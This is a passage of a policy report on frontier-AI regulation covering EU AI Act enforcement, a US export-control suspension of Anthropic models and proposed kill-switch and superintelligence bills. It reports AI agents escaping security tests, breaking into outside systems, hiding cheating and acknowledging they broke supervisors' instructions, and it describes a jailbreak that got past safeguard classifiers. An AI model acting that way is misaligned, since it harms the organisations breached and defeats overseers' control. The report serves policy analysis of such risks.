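which is about 11 days of sales. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Even the smaller sum is several times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

The Commission's power to order a withdrawal also depends on the fine, which a provider faces if it refuses to withdraw its model. Suppose the same company earns a quarter of its revenue, €5 billion a year, in the EU. If it took all its models off the European market, it would lose €600 million in sales in about 44 days. A company facing a long withdrawal might find it cheaper to refuse and pay, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again. But European business customers might not want to keep using a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, and the risk of losing them could be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

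### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

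Signatories to the safety chapter write a safety framework, set their own limits for acceptable risk and agree not to release a model that exceeds them. They also send the AI Office a report on each model. For a first incident report, the code defines "without undue delay" as within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

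The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a suitable evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception avoids the FRONTIER Act's problem with a shortage of verifiers, but gives companies a reason not to search hard.

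ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act itself requires outside testing of very capable models. That seems to overstate the requirement. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't say who must do it, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Commission would have a strong case against a signatory of the code of practice that used no outside evaluator, but a weaker one against Meta, which hasn't signed the code.

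A company that signs the code gets an accepted way to show that it complies. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. Signing doesn't protect a company from investigation, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and the Commission is now questioning them more closely than any other companies.

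### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU has delayed large parts of the AI Act, but not the parts on frontier models. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules for software used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from August 2028, a year late. The Commission's power to fine model providers still began on schedule.

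The package made some rules stricter. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The revision of the AI Act may also affect frontier models indirectly, by giving the AI Office more to do. The Office now enforces the rules for AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Stieffatre reports in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* that national governments tried during the negotiations to reduce the Office's discretion while putting its investigations on a firmer legal basis.

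### The first four months of enforcement

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office treats technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published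 summaries of their training data.

By then the Commission also had two serious incidents to look into. The first was the July escape from OpenAI's security test, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ECO describes more than 700 agents working together. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had set up the environment incorrectly, so a model meant to be in a simulation had real internet access. Claude got in with fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

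Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office considered the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents would miss any that the companies' own monitoring doesn't detect.

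The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the Commission asked the companies to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

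Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was studying the replies. As of early December, the Commission has used Article 91 but has not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

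This is slow compared with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, though the comparison is a little unfair, because the tests were over by the time the companies disclosed them and there was no obvious product to suspend. But the Commission has not yet shown that it could act quickly against a model that was doing harm.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude testing is outside the Commission's authority.

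There are three possible answers to them. First, Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that stem from "development", a word that would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so a company testing a model it already sold in Europe couldn't rely on it. Third, the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions. This helps the Commission less, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a product, and these companies thought their models were in a sealed environment.

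The Commission's position looks reasonable for models already on sale but doubtful for models that were never released. Leaving unreleased models uncovered would be a serious gap, which the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid by covering internal use. The EU could close it by applying the incident and security duties from the end of training, whether or not the company has released the model.

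### Cost and delayed releases

Kaplan warned that the code would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back the companies that build on them. The direct cost to the largest developers is probably modest, because California already requires much of the same work.

Smaller developers have a better complaint, because the Act has no revenue test. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that could afford this would have the same basic duties as Google, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would exempt it from their heavier rules. It could contest the presumption, but it would need to show that its model was well behind the leaders, which might worry investors.

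Critics also say that European rules make companies release products later in Europe, or not at all. This has happened, but the best-known cases have little to do with the AI Act. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model the same year and complained that European regulation was unpredictable, while its main dispute with European regulators was over the use of personal data. The AI Act has no waiting period, so a company that has finished its assessment can release a model in Europe and America on the same day. It may still hesitate if it doesn't know how the Commission will judge the assessment, but clearer guidance would help with that more than weaker rules would.

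### Whether the AI Office has enough experts

Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would increase the total by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the safety team worked only on the five or so leading developers, it would have fewer than eight people for each.

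The Commission has responded by appointing a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to systemic risks, and an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and in July it announced plans for an EU evaluation centre that should open in 2027. These plans are sensible, but the Commission gained the power to evaluate models before it had much of the capacity to use it. It will probably have to rely on outside experts for its first evaluations.

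Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right because a gap in a small company's training-data summary is much less urgent than a model that breaks into other companies' systems. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

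### Pressure from the United States

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, he said Europe was "robbing" American firms and would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke tariffs that cost Europe far more than the fine raised.

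A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU would enforce the AI Act in full and that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. Virkkunen points out that several American states are investigating the incidents too, which makes it harder to present the European inquiry as an attack on American business. The Google fine is better evidence of the Commission's willingness to enforce the law than either statement, because the Commission penalised a large American company despite the threats.

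The Commission could still quietly back down by prolonging its talks with the companies and never opening a formal case. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups warned the Commission's leaders in a letter that the system would lose credibility if they never used penalties. Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years. The six months end in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

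## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models under US export controls

The US government forced two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to them, and Anthropic disabled both for all users worldwide. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The European Commission has not yet restricted a model under the AI Act.

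### From the release to the return of access

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests at once.

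Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone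 that evening. Its older models stayed available.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick was also holding regular calls with the company. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

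On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because the government could approve its users by name.

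### How an export law took a model offline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department usually publishes a rule that lists the controlled items. It can also send a company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

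To use such a letter against Fable 5, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown calls both steps novel in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under this older rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer used Fable 5 in a San Francisco office, that would count as an export to Canada.

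The act punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. A company that doesn't know which of its users are foreign can't risk leaving the model on for anyone, so a rule about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown. Reddie suggests a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. The second was a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Mayer Brown points out that the rule applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for an order that also covered British and Canadian users.

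Remote access is the weakest part of the government's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that using software over the cloud is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. This is weaker evidence that the department lacks that power, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency may already have. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the model's answers could be the export. Each answer does reach the user, but the letter controlled the models and didn't identify any particular answers.

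Opinions differ on whether the order was lawful. Three days after it was issued, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. An agency can change its reading of its own rules, and the statute's language on emerging technology is broad.

Export law gives a company very little protection against such an order. This one took effect at once, and Anthropic says it at first received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company could apply for a licence, but federal rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The act also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution.

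Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but withdrew the case soon after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so no court has decided whether the order was legal. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also be lifted before a court rules on it.

Export controls also leave large gaps. They apply to foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality could keep serving American citizens, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's network. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to identify which of their users are foreign and which of their tools call the restricted models. If developers also build checks on nationality, the next order will block much less use than this one did. An order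 also would not prevent a company from training a model or letting its American staff use it internally.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model's weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

### The government's reasons, and what is still unknown

Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no facts to explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Both accounts of the afternoon may be accurate if officials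 demanded action over the phone and Anthropic did not think the evidence justified it.

According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. He may be right about the law, but a review would have been useful because several agencies, including CAISI, had been working with Anthropic on these risks for weeks.

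*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks when he eased the order on 26 June. After lifting it, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The department negotiated these terms privately and did not publish an explanation in the Federal Register, although it does so for many export restrictions.

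The government has never published the evidence behind the order, and the jailbreak explains only part of the order. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fear of foreign spies would explain both restrictions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The reporting relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

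It is also unclear whether the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, repeats this as fact. But the person was anonymous and on Anthropic's side of the dispute. Helping to test a model's safeguards is different from approving its release, and the June executive order did not make anyone responsible for approving models.

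### Did the suspension make anyone safer?

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many weaker ones could identify them too. All eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration of an exploit. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people can repeat the test, and many outside security experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

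Anthropic's filters also make a bypass look more alarming than it may be. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that gets slightly past them will usually unlock only harmless work. Because this margin is so wide, people will find minor bypasses fairly often, and a bypass alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous. That depends on whether the bypass gives an attacker something that other tools don't.

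The government couldn't have known all this on the first afternoon. Outsiders had beaten a safeguard within three days of launch, and a worse bypass might have followed. This would have justified a short pause. But testing a few other models on the same vulnerabilities would probably have taken a day or two, so keeping Fable 5 off the market for 19 days is much harder to justify.

The suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Since the original bypass gave attackers so little help, the classifier probably reduced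 the risk only slightly.

Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more. It offered earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this extended existing cooperation, so only part of it can be attributed to the order.

But the order also took a security tool away from defenders, because Mythos 5's partners lost access to it for two weeks. Read literally, the order also barred UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, from using either model. Legion said that members of its software team in Canada had lost access and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The description of the harm seems exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been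 out for only three days and Anthropic's previous models still worked. A similar order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

### OpenAI's limited release and "licensing in practice"

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the launch, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes. On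 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Issued an order three days after release | Made a request before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | No customers | A small group of partners |
| Delay | 19 days | 12 days until the government cleared a broad launch |
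| Legal penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None |

One innocent explanation for the contrast is that Anthropic's model was already public and OpenAI's wasn't. But GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, stayed on sale throughout. The government has never explained why the same ability justified restricting one company's product and not another's. Its separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI makes it easier to suspect favouritism, although no public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order. Amazon has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, so its role makes it less likely that a competitor simply invented a complaint.

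Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, applies that label to the administration's unpublished framework for testing models. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner argues that no developer can treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

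Some conservatives reached the same conclusion earlier. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary scheme as compulsory approval. In *Trump's shadow AI policy*, Axios gave the wider pattern that name because officials intervene company by company and never state the rules.

The administration can answer that the June order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to wait. That is legally correct. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 without permission, and the government would then have had to send another letter based on the same doubtful reading of export law. But a company with a product worth billions may not want to test that reading in court while its model is offline. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" also supports Conner.

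The clearest evidence for the argument comes from two releases in a single month, so it shows that the government can act as a licensing authority, but not that it always does. If this is licensing, it lacks the published standard, decision deadline and way to appeal that make normal licensing tolerable for companies. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS quotes. Conner warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders can't rule them out while the framework remains secret.

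### How each side used the episode

People who want Congress to create a power to halt models treated the suspension as an example of how such a power should not be used. On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that the government needs such a power in extraordinary situations, but said the order did not follow a consistent, rules-based process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes him calling for protection from "impulse and political favoritism". Conner would allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn them.

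The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and the export control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

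These rules would probably have prevented the June order or made it much shorter. But the proposal would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which is too strict for the worst dangers. The government would have to wait for a model to start helping people make a pathogen before suspending it. Requiring a written finding of likely severe harm would keep most of the protection without that delay.

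The Atlantic Council also worries that companies will stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to a shutdown. Researchers might become more reluctant to report jailbreaks for the same reason, which would leave more flaws unrepaired. Published severity criteria would help, because a company could predict that reporting a minor flaw would lead to a repair and not a ban. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

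Opponents of government control drew the opposite lesson. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

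R Street's objection is strong against an order like the one in June, but weaker against a law that requires evidence of catastrophic danger. The episode shows that officials will use old powers in an emergency if Congress doesn't give them better ones, so refusing to pass a new law wouldn't prevent government intervention. Passing one might not prevent a similar order either, because the FRONTIER Act would bar export controls only when they are justified by imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could send much the same letter even with that act in force, unless Congress also decided whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

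## Bills to require a shutdown switch or ban superintelligence

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter because customers reached the model through hosted services. No American law requires developers to keep that ability. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and pause the development of other advanced models.

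### The duty to keep an off switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little under the states' threshold of 10^26. If the price halved, it would buy 1.4 × 10^26, so the bill's threshold, measured in operations, would rise as chips improved. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

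A company is covered only if it offers the system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model in its first year because the model earned nothing the year before. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large AI systems, and should say so.

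The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have 90 days to write rules. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graded response:

1. Slow the model down, or give it fewer users or less computing power.
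2. Disable one capability, for instance the ability to run code.
3. Suspend the model.
4. Shut it down.

At any of these stages, a company might move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This could matter a lot to a hospital or power company that had built its operations around the model. A company with only an all-or-nothing switch will probably hesitate to use it. But the bill requires the Secretary only to consider the graded scheme, so the final rules could leave it out.

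### When officials could order a shutdown

Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
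- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

The Secretary's power to act would come too late when people misuse a model. If a model began giving useful advice on making a pathogen, the Secretary probably could not act until the advice had contributed to deaths. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover that danger before it caused harm.

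The trigger for misbehaviour by the model itself is very broad. A coding agent that switched off a log to finish a task faster would qualify even if it did no damage. The company's main protection is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That might include the incident that made the bill urgent, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test in July. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sealed environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Legislators could easily add a sentence saying so. The bill also seems to exclude models that a company uses only internally.

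Once it received an order, the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users. Officials would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Orders under the bill would not expire, which is strange because the FRONTIER Act's orders lapse after 45 or 90 days.

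Under Lieu's bill, defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The $20 million penalty is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, but Lieu's bill has no prison terms.

### Copies that no order can reach

A hosted model runs in a data centre, and users send their requests there. The company can stop the model by refusing requests or turning off the servers. The company has no such control over a copy that someone runs from published or stolen weights, or one that the model itself has made on another computer.

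Lieu's bill mostly doesn't cover open weights, because a developer that only publishes weights doesn't offer a hosted service. A large cloud company that sells access to an open model might be covered. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points to the closed models that are already breaking into other companies, which is a fair reason to start with them. But if open models stay only months behind, a shutdown order will allow some time to patch systems without eliminating the capability.

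Even for hosted models, a shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows to press it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would then give a company 15 days to report an incident, so officials might not hear about it until a month after it began. A model copying itself elsewhere would need far less time. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours, as in New York's law, would help more than a larger fine.

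### How the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. A model that only equals human performance no longer qualifies on that basis. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

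The bill would separately ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which it lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more of the traits listed below.

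| Criterion | Do existing models meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Exceeds human performance across most domains | Probably yes on written tasks if the comparison is with an average adult; no if it is with the best specialist in each field |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No public evidence that any model could, and no safe way to test it directly |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably |
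| Can get round restrictions to hack computers | Yes |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uncertain, and it depends on how much help counts |
| Can deceive people | Yes |
| Can modify its own functions | Yes if writing its own tools counts; less clear if it must change its own weights |

The evidence is clearest for hacking. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Deception takes even less capability than that example implies, since any decent chatbot can bluff in a card game.

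On research, Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. People could argue over whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers the capacity to "automate" research, and its sponsors said in September that today's models can do this.

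Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That may be true of simple products, but Reason's reading of the text is more convincing for the leading models, because they already show several of the traits and the ban extends to possession. The provision would work more like a recall of existing models than a pause. If the sponsors don't intend that, they could set a measurable level for each trait, or have a trait trigger a government review instead of a ban.

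### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. None of the other American bills proposes licensing at both the training and release stages.

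The bill sets no end date for the pause. The EU's AI Office is still short of experts, so staffing a whole cabinet department could take years. The condition for ending it also gives the president a lot of control. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by hiring lenient officials and publishing weak rules. A fixed term that Congress had to vote to extend would be harder to manipulate.

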